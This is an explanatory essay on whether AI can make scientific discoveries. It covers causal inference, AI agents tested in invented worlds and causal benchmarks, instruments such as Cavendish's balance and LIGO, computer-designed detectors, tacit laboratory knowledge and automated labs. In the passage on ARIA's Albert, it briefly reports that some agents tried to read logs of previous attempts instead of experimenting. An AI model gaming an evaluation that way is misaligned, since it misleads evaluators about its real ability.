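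Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that no hidden common causes or feedback loops exist, and that each experiment reveals exactly which variables depend on which. Living cells violate these assumptions, because genes regulate one another in loops and biologists do not measure everything in the cell. Real experiments are also noisy, so each of the ten might need thousands of samples.

### Choosing the next experiment

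An investigator can rarely plan every experiment in advance. A common rule for choosing the next one is to maximise expected information gain, which the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. The investigator lists the hypotheses, gives each a probability *p*, and measures the overall uncertainty as

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an uncertainty of one bit, and a certainty has none. The expected gain from an experiment *e* is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after its possible results *r*:

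EIG(*e*) = *H*(now) − Σ P(*r* | *e*) *H*(after *r*).

An investigator who thinks machines A and B equally likely expects to gain no information from another printout. If she instead holds X at 1, Y comes up 1 with probability 0.7, which raises the probability of machine A to 0.64, or 0 with probability 0.3, which lowers it to 0.17. On average, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.853 bits, so she expects to gain 0.147 bits. In 2001 Kevin Murphy, and independently Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, used the same idea to choose which variable in a causal network to set next.

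The rule works only with the hypotheses on the list. If the machine is really C and the investigator has not thought of C, she will hold X at 1, see Y come up 1 half the time and become confident that the machine is B. She could have discovered her mistake by holding Y at 1, but once she feels sure of B, the rule gives her no reason to do so.

### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Kepler's ellipses show where an undisturbed planet will be, but not where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine. Newton's law covers both. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the orbit study that Zahavy cited, tests whether a machine that learns only to predict also learns Newton's law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99%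 of the variation.

They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For one of five samples of solar systems, the software returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

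Two replies from February 2026 suggest that the model failed for reasons other than being limited to watching. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data and varied how many past positions the model received. A model given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, while a model given only two encoded the force, with an *R*² of about 0.999 (where 1 is perfect). The model given 100 positions predicted better, so anyone who selected models by accuracy would have chosen the one that encoded the ellipse rather than the force.

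Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test's extra training destroyed knowledge the model already had. When they left the model unchanged and fitted a simple linear readout to its internal values, they recovered the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after retraining. Their reply conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues, who think the original model represented positions too poorly to contain the law. Both groups knew which law to look for.

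Either way, the orbits contained enough information to find the force once the researchers made suitable assumptions, such as that the next position depends only on the last two. But according to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), designers who build in physical assumptions too rigidly can suppress the effect they hope to find.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested whether language models can discover laws by experimenting. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, an agent whose parts take turns proposing hypotheses, picking an experiment and carrying it out. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds. Each world had three to six simulated instruments and about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth.

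Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of causal relationships, it found every law with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. ARIA scored generously, counting the best of three runs and deducting nothing for false laws. It also had to isolate the runs, because some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

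Models did worse when they could only read about an invented world. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three models written descriptions of 10 to 12 phenomena and asked them to infer the laws and make predictions. They passed 6 of 15 attempts in a world where force is proportional to speed, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated world. There, they usually predicted the right direction of change but got the size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. The worlds and the marking differed from ARIA's, so the results do not show how much the instruments helped. A fair comparison would put the same model in the same world with and without them. Qiu, Li and Wang (2026) have not yet compared agents in the simulated chemistry laboratory they built for *ChemWorld*,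 but it would suit such tests because researchers can change one hidden law and keep everything else the same.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, studied where agents go wrong. They gave 13 models simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names and asked which variables directly affect an outcome. Each observation used part of a budget, and each experiment used more. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78% in systems with linear effects. But the agents ran controlled experiments, changing one variable while holding the others constant, only at the largest budget, and in only 15% of attempts there. Of the errors the researchers could attribute, 94.4% came from poor experiments and the rest from poor interpretation.

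Older algorithms can be better than language models at working out causes by intervening. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) scored agents on how accurately they recovered the causal links in a simulated system. A classical statistical method with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random guessing scored 23.6%, slightly above GPT-5.4. They present these numbers as a calibration of their test, and newer models have since replaced both language models.

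*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) used newer models and real laboratory data. Each of its six tasks comes from a published study in biology, chemistry or materials science. In one, an agent looks for good conditions for the Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining carbon-based molecules. It can order 48 measurements in each of four rounds, from 2,764 possibilities. To pass, it must find enough good conditions and produce a formula that ranks untested conditions well. The pass marks are high enough that strategies that ignore earlier results almost always fail.

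Agents passed 51 of 180 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. Of the 129 failures, 29 had too few good finds, 34 had a poor formula and 66 had both. In a search for DNA-cutting enzymes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good ones, more than the 190 required. But many were near-duplicates, and they covered only 142 families, fewer than the 175 required.

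In five of the six tasks, the software looks up the value that the original researchers measured instead of running a new experiment, so the agents are choosing which of those researchers' interventions to see.

### Discoveries by people who did not intervene

Newton's theory of gravity is the obvious counterexample to the claim that science needs intervention, because nobody had moved a planet or a moon when he worked it out. Kepler had found his laws in Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so Newton reasoned that if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's. That gives 9.8 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the Moon's orbit.

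But Newton also relied on experiments done on Earth. Galileo had rolled balls down slopes, and Newton had swung pendulums containing different materials to check that gravity accelerates them equally. The planets are also unusually easy to understand by watching, since almost nothing except gravity affects their motion. Biologists and economists usually study systems with more hidden causes.

In 1854, John Snow, a London doctor, wanted to know whether dirty water spread cholera. Two companies supplied water to homes in the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's. The company, not Snow, had changed the water supply, and it had done so without regard to which households were likely to fall ill. This is why researchers call such cases natural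 experiments.

Sometimes an outside event only nudges the variable that a researcher cares about. Researchers can then use the event as an instrumental variable, provided that it affects the outcome only through that variable and shares no causes with the outcome. The economist Joshua Angrist used the American draft lottery for the Vietnam War to estimate how military service affected earnings. Among white men born in 1950, a draft-eligible number raised the chance of serving by about 15.9 percentage points and lowered average earnings in 1981 by about $436. Dividing the two gives

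$436 ÷ 0.159 ≈ $2,740

for the yearly cost of service to the men whom the lottery caused to serve. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, many men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, which could change their earnings in another way. Epidemiologists do something similar with genes, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. In that case, no person intervenes at all.

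Machines can learn how to experiment from records of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate recorded experts, who tested small causal systems and then used what they found. The agent then experimented successfully on systems with causal links that were not in the recordings. Although it learned passively, the recordings contained many interventions, and the agent could act on the systems during testing.

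The hierarchy theorem therefore requires less than Kelly's call for AIs "embodied in the world" might suggest. Something has to separate a variable from its usual causes, whether a scientist, a water company, a lottery or the shuffling of genes. Otherwise, the reasoner needs an assumption strong enough to replace the intervention, and people often trust such assumptions because of interventions made elsewhere. But the reasoner doesn't have to do the intervening. When Liu, Peng and colleagues gave a mid-tier model the results of well-controlled experiments, it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when it was given the same amount of data from poorly controlled experiments.

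A reasoner that cannot act cannot choose which interventions to make, so it can study only those that have already happened and that somebody recorded. It can learn from Danisco's experiment, but if nobody has ever removed a particular enzyme from a cell, it has no result to read.

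## How new instruments open up new discoveries

Some results are missing from the record because nobody had an instrument that could detect them. A webcam cannot detect the gravitational pull between two apples, but Henry Cavendish measured a similar pull between lead balls in 1797 and 1798. He used an instrument that the geologist John Michell had devised to find the density of the Earth but died before using. Like most measuring instruments, it turns a physical effect into a signal, amplifies the signal, and keeps out disturbances. The user calibrates it against something known and then reads off a number.

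### Cavendish's balance

Cavendish hung a wooden rod about 1.8 metres long from a thin wire, with a lead ball of 0.73 kg at each end. Beside each small ball he could place a lead ball of 158 kg, with their centres about 23 cm apart. By Newton's law, the force between them is

*F* = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 158 × 0.73) / 0.23² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons.

This is about 55,000 times the pull between the two apples, but only one fifty-millionth of the small ball's weight.

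The wire amplifies the effect because it barely resists twisting. If the rod takes a time *T* to swing back and forth once, and its own mass is small, a steady force moves each ball by

*x* = *aT*²/4π²,

where *a* is the acceleration that the force would give to a free ball. Here *a* is 2 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared and *T* is about 15 minutes, so the ball moves about 4 mm. A wire that doubled the swing time would quadruple the movement.

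A faint draught can push harder on the balance than the gravitational pull of the lead balls. Cavendish therefore kept the balance in a wooden case inside a closed building, moved the large balls with pulleys from outside, and read the rod's position through telescopes in the walls. He also compared readings with the large balls on opposite sides of the small ones, which cancelled any constant twist in the wire. But that comparison cannot remove a disturbance that moves with the balls. When the pull seemed to grow during the hour after he moved them, he suspected magnetism, and then air currents from balls slightly warmer than the case. To test the second explanation, he warmed the balls on purpose, and the drift got worse.

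Cavendish also used the swing time to work out how stiff the wire was. He already knew how strongly the Earth pulled on the same small balls, since that is their weight. From the ratio of the two pulls, he calculated that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water. The modern figure is 5.51, although laboratories still disagree about the exact strength of gravity.

### Do experimenters find effects or make them?

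The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that his colleagues had paid too little attention to this kind of work. In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, he argued that scientists often "create the phenomena which then become the centrepieces of theory", rather than finding them in nature and then explaining them. One of his examples is the Hall effect. In 1879 the American physicist Edwin Hall ran a current along a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field and detected a small voltage across the strip. Hacking argued that this effect did not exist in a pure form anywhere until people built the apparatus.

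*Science, Technology and Experiments; The Natural versus the Artificial* accepts that experimenters create phenomena, but denies that this makes the phenomena artificial. Hall chose where to put the gold leaf, but he did not choose the size of the voltage. Whether or not the phenomena are artificial, people who had only observed the world would not have recorded a Hall voltage. The leading textbook would not have helped them much either, because a passage in it by James Clerk Maxwell implied that there would be no such effect. Hall ran the experiment because he doubted that passage.

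Hacking also held that experiment has a life of its own: experimenters often work without a theory to test, and their results can outlast the theories of the day. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was trying out coloured filters for looking at the Sun and noticed that some let through more heat than others. He then used thermometers to show that sunlight also heats the region just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where nothing is visible.

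If no theory predicts a result, the experimenter needs some other reason to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* traces the modern debate to Hacking, who asked how to distinguish a valid result from an artefact of the apparatus. Part of his answer was to observe the same thing with instruments that work in different ways. Biologists see the same small bodies in blood cells with electron and fluorescence microscopes, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false picture.

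Davis Baird, another philosopher, went further in his 2004 book *Thing Knowledge*, arguing that instruments carry knowledge, as sentences do. After Michael Faraday made a wire rotate around a magnet in 1821, he sent small working copies of the device to colleagues. Those who disagreed about the explanation could still all see the wire turn. A sceptic can reply that the knowledge belongs to the people who build and use the device. Even then, someone who has read every paper about an instrument may still lack something its builder put into it but never wrote down.

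The opposing tradition, which includes Karl Popper, holds that theory guides the experimenter from the first plan to the last adjustment. Cavendish's balance fits this view well, since few people would have had reason to hang lead balls in a sealed room without Newton's law. Maxwell's equations are another example. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Maxwell wrote them to unify the known laws of electricity and magnetism, and that they also implied electromagnetic waves. Heinrich Hertz then built a transmitter and a receiver and produced the waves in the 1880s.

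In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) traced the origins of ten of the most widely used tools and found nearly the opposite. Most of their inventors had run into the limits of an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope, and Arne Tiselius then invented electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge did not separate proteins well enough. Most of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money.

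The electron microscope is mixed evidence on whether new instruments depend on theory. Ernst Ruska relied on Hans Busch's calculation that a magnetic coil can focus electrons much as a glass lens focuses light. But when he started, he had not heard of Louis de Broglie's theory that electrons behave as waves. That wave behavior sets the limit on how much detail the microscope can show, and de Broglie's theory best explains why the instrument was worth building.

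### Counting the discoveries

The physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven scientific revolutions driven by new concepts in the last 500 years, from Copernicus to quantum mechanics, and about twenty driven by new tools. He returned to the question in an essay for *Science*, *History of science. Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (Dyson, 2012). Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* describes it as a contrast between Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about changes of ideas, and the historian Peter Galison, who wrote about laboratory equipment. The count is Dyson's own judgement, and a historian could easily draw up a different list.

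Alexander Krauss tried to count more systematically in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). He classified 761 discoveries, mainly using the publication that announced each one. The sample includes all 533 discoveries that won a science Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, plus 228 others from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries.

| What the discoverers did | Share of 761 discoveries |
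|---|---|
| Used observation | 94% |
| Tested a hypothesis | 81% |
| Ran an experiment | 75% |
| Did all three | 71% |
| Used a sophisticated method or instrument | 100% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes qualifies, although he needed no instrument. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that such a broad category would exclude.

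Some of the 25% of discoveries that Krauss classes as made without an experiment did depend on one. He includes the structure of DNA because it came from observational images. But Rosalind Franklin's laboratory prepared DNA fibres, controlled their humidity and fired X-rays at them, which is an experiment in the ordinary sense. He also includes Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect, for which other people had already done the experiments. The share of discoveries that needed no experiment by anyone must therefore be well below 25%.

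A larger problem is that a tool can make a discovery possible without causing it. The people who discovered the structure of DNA needed to be able to read, for example, but literacy doesn't explain their discovery. Krauss's sample also contains only successes. To estimate what a new instrument contributes, we would want to know how many laboratories had it and found nothing important, and how many discoveries were made only after someone had a new idea, though the instrument was already available.

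The timing of discoveries is better evidence. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a lucky moment, and that these surprises commonly came shortly after someone first used a powerful new tool. He argues that other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discoveries. That is plausible for the first planet found around another Sun-like star, which was detected with a new spectrograph. It is less convincing for X-rays, another of his examples, because physicists had been experimenting with discharge tubes for decades before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed the rays in 1895. The discovery required both the tube and someone who would investigate why a screen across the room was glowing.

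### Microbes, microwaves and gravitational waves

In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant who made his own microscopes, wanted to know why pepper is hot. He soaked peppercorns in water, looked at the water through a tiny glass lens and saw creatures, some of them bacteria, that were far smaller than any he had seen. The Royal Society in London asked Robert Hooke to check, and Hooke eventually saw them too.

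People guessed that invisible living things existed long before anyone saw them. The Roman writer Varro, for example, suggested that tiny creatures from swamps cause disease. But he didn't describe their shapes, their numbers or how they live. Which organisms exist depends on billions of years of evolutionary accidents, so nobody could have worked out those details from general principles without observing the organisms.

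The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, also surprised the people who found it. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Labs for radio astronomy. They compared it with a reference source cooled by liquid helium and found more noise than they could explain, equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. The noise came from every direction at all times of year. They removed two pigeons from the antenna and cleaned up the droppings, but the noise remained.

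Yet Penzias and Wilson's discovery did not, in principle, require luck. In 1941 Andrew McKellar had inferred from starlight that cyanogen molecules in space were at about 2.3 kelvin, and nobody understood why. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a hot early universe should have left radiation at about 5 kelvin. A reader who combined these results could have made a strong case for the radiation before Penzias and Wilson switched on their receiver. Their surprise is therefore weak evidence that reasoning could not have reached the result.

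LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, is an instrument built to test a prediction. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 from his new theory of general relativity, although he later nearly published an argument that they did not exist. A passing wave stretches one arm of an L-shaped detector and shortens the other. The first wave that LIGO detected, in 2015, produced a change of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres over four kilometres, roughly 1/400 of the width of a proton.

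LIGO's chain of steps resembles Cavendish's. Mirrors in each arm send the light back and forth about 300 times, which amplifies the effect. Pendulums and a vacuum isolate the mirrors, and a second detector 3,000 km away helps to rule out local disturbances, since a passing lorry shakes only one of them. For calibration, the operators push the mirrors with laser light of known power. In 2010 a few team members secretly added a fake signal to test whether the analysts would find it, and they did.

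Theorists predicted gravitational waves and the shape of the signal from two colliding black holes. But general relativity does not specify how many such pairs the universe contains or how heavy they are. The black holes behind the first detected signal were about 29 and 36 times as massive as the Sun, heavier than any previously known black hole formed from a star. Without instruments, a reasoner can work out what follows from known laws much better than what happens to exist.

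### Detectors designed by computer

If instruments matter this much, computers might contribute more by designing them than by trying to replace them. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review in *Nature* of a book by Krauss, suggests that this might be AI's most important contribution to science. The best-known example is *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025.

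A designer has to choose a detector's layout as well as settings such as lengths and laser power. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters, which divide a beam of light in two, allow more than 100 million layouts. Krenn and colleagues made the problem manageable by starting with a grid of beamsplitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so a program can change the layout by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and some settings of a grid reproduce LIGO's layout.

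The program Urania began with thousands of grids and ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel, each adjusting the numbers to improve the score. The score was the simulated sensitivity at 100 frequencies, with penalties for putting too much light on any component. With fewer frequencies, Urania produced designs that scored well only because they had narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

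The new designs had to beat Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade, after software had retuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for the same target. A new design could therefore beat Voyager only by having a better layout, and more than 50 designs did.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
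| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the neutron stars. But a detector *k* times as sensitive can pick up events *k* times as far away and covers *k*³ times the volume, so the neutron-star design could detect about 69 times as many events.

Krenn and colleagues simplified the neutron-star layout to make it easier to understand and build, which halved its sensitivity. By the same cube rule, the gain in events drops to about nine times. The comparisons in the table also leave out thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirrors' coatings, which was unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities. Lengthening those cavities to at least five metres helped, but the broadband design still needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low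 frequencies.

Nobody has built any of the detectors, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Rana Adhikari's research group, Caltech Experimental Gravity. The model omits ground vibration and several other disturbances, and the group warns that adding them may change which layout is best. The group suggests starting with a tabletop prototype.

Physicists have already learned something from the designs, though. One used an extra three-kilometre ring to circulate the light before it reached the detector. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari said that it took months to understand, and that the program was probably using a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. He estimated that the insight would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start, enough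 to detect a third to a half more events. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new analysis tools to use such unfamiliar designs.

Another computer-designed experiment has passed a physical test. Krenn's team used different software to find a simpler way to entangle, or link the quantum states of, two particles that have never met. The layout looked so odd that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. In December 2024, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

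The searches are also getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. They started with a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which were feasible. The network then proposed better designs, which they checked with the simulator and used as new training data. For a three-by-three grid, this method reached a given sensitivity in under three and a half hours, compared with more than 32 hours using the simulator alone.

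Krenn and colleagues say such a search needs a very large space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. The objective doesn't have to specify what the instrument will find. A computer programmed with the laws of optics could have designed Leeuwenhoek a better microscope by aiming for finer detail, even with no information about bacteria. But a simulator includes only the effects its programmers know about, so no search of this kind could have produced an X-ray camera before Röntgen discovered X-rays.

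A finished design also still has to be built. Caltech Experimental Gravity calculates that some of the beamsplitters in Urania's detectors would need a reflectivity within about 0.1% of the intended value, and somebody has to make them that precisely, mount them and keep them aligned.

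## Laboratory skill and how much of it machines have acquired

Mounting and aligning a beamsplitter takes skill, and people who have such skills often cannot put them fully into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, called what they know "tacit knowledge". One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright. At speed *v*, a lean of angle θ is in balance when the turn has a radius of

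*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning five degrees at 5 metres per second needs a turn with a radius of about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and a beginner who learned it would still fall off, because nobody can work out the radius and steer to match it several times a second. A computer can, though, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. Polanyi's example shows that people cannot learn to cycle from a rule, but not that there is no rule.

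### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins traced the spread of a new kind of laser between laboratories. The transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser sends a very short electrical pulse through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

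In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Several had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody who had worked in one.

Collins later explained one of the failures in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A circuit diagram shows which parts the wires connect but not how long the wires are. People who worked from one naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge, on the bench and ran a long lead up to the top electrode. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The lead's length matters because the pulse has to end before the gas breaks down into an arc. The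 pulse's duration is proportional to √(*LC*), where *C* is the capacitance and *L* is the inductance, which grows roughly in line with the length of the lead. A lead four times as long therefore makes the pulse last about twice as long.

Even people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. One laboratory passed on the shape of its electrodes as equations, and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very closely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

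Some of the missing information was a trade secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Yet the advice to keep the lead short fits into a single sentence. The study is therefore good evidence that the articles of the time were inadequate, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written a better one.

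### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's other well-known case concerns sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors like LIGO. They wanted a material that would ring for a very long time after a knock, a property they express as the quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, the vibration shrinks to 37% of its original size in a time

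τ = *Q* / (π*f*).

The test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University claimed values of *Q* up to 4 × 10⁸, which would mean 53 minutes of ringing. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow measured a *Q* above about 5 × 10⁷, which would mean less than seven minutes of ringing.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at the University of Glasgow finally managed to measure the *Q* of a sapphire crystal. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, switches off the field and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes *Q* look too low.

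Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high *Q* on either visit. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting much above 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked. He returned with another crystal, and in June 1999, after another week of work, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸.

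The Glasgow group had learned to use fine silk thread instead of steel piano wire, and to grease it. The Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book but didn't say how much to use. Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists found that only some people's skin worked, and they began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebook. They also learned patience. They would once have accepted a low result after getting it in several runs, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny changes for days.

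Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on and a paper usually does not.

| Kind | Why the paper leaves it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author hides it or has no room for it | Doing trial runs in a poorer vacuum to save time |
| Mismatched salience | The author does not realise that readers need it | Hanging the crystal on a very short thread |
| Ostensive | Somebody has to point to it or show it | How much grease is enough |
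| Unrecognised | Nobody has noticed that it matters | A habit that a visitor copies without thinking |
| Uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically in one's native language |

Only the last kind might be impossible to write down, and Collins thought none of it had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the language of physics. An Australian group also briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. People can evidently reinvent a skill on their own, although Collins thought they usually learned it from somebody else. He suggested that papers should at least record how many attempts a result had taken, so that readers would know how long to persist.

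### How experimenters know that an experiment has worked

The builder of a laser can see whether there is a beam, and a high *Q* reading for sapphire is convincing because nearly every mistake makes *Q* too low. Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985) describes a case with no such check. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that gravitational waves were making large aluminium bars in his laboratory vibrate. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their bars were good enough. The obvious test of a bar was whether it detected gravitational waves, but nobody knew whether there were any to detect. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Experimenters need a working apparatus to find the correct result, but they judge whether the apparatus works by whether it gives the correct result.

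Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, replied that physicists had good ways out of the circle. They could feed a bar small pulses of known energy, and Weber's critics detected these more reliably with their method of analysis than he did with his. Weber had also reported matching signals from two laboratories after a mistake about time zones led him to compare recordings made four hours apart. Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if it resembles the real signal. That is true, but a good theory can predict what the signal should look like. LIGO's operators had such a theory when they calibrated their detector by pushing its mirrors with light.

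Software that runs experiments has to work out why a result looks wrong. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent at Google to dilute dyes in eleven steps, halving the concentration each time. The final concentration should have been 2,048 times lower, but for most of the dyes it was only about 60 times lower, because each step diluted the dye by a factor of about 1.45. The agent blamed poor mixing. A person then watched a video taken from the side and saw that the pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where they drew up the densest dye. Some tips were also pressed flat against the floor, which partly blocked them. The agent's diagnosis was partly right, but more mixing with a blocked tip would not have solved the problem. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed from bottom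 to top, and each step then diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

### Unwritten is not unwritable

Much of what Collins's physicists could not find in print has since been published, or could be. He noted in 1974 that a new article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. In the sapphire paper he listed several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine: people talk to each other, scientists work out why a step matters, a skill spreads through a community, or somebody builds a machine to do the difficult part.

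A machine may not need the skill put into words. A technician who says that a plate "feels" properly seated is responding to forces that a sensor can measure. A robot could find the right amount of grease by trying many amounts and measuring *Q* after each.

Collins has since changed his objection. According to Taber's (2013) review of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he came to see the most important tacit knowledge as something that belongs to a society and that people acquire by living in it. He thought machines lacked it. In 2000, he had said that people could pass on the ability to write acceptable sentences only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have made his view of machines harder to defend, because they learned this ability by imitating what people had written. But a model that writes well about pipetting may not have learned how far above the bottom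 of a well to hold the tip.

### One round in an automated laboratory

In an automated laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine the next choice. Adam, built by Ross King and colleagues to study yeast, was the first machine to discover something new this way. Biologists knew that yeast made certain enzymes but not which genes coded for them. Adam worked out candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism, grew strains that lacked those genes, and compared their growth with and without particular chemicals. In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses, and that they had checked some of its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King still lists "tacit experimental understanding"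 among the things people do better.

More recently, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The mixture contains cell extract, DNA and a few dozen other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a sample's brightness shows how much protein it contains. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a five-step cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

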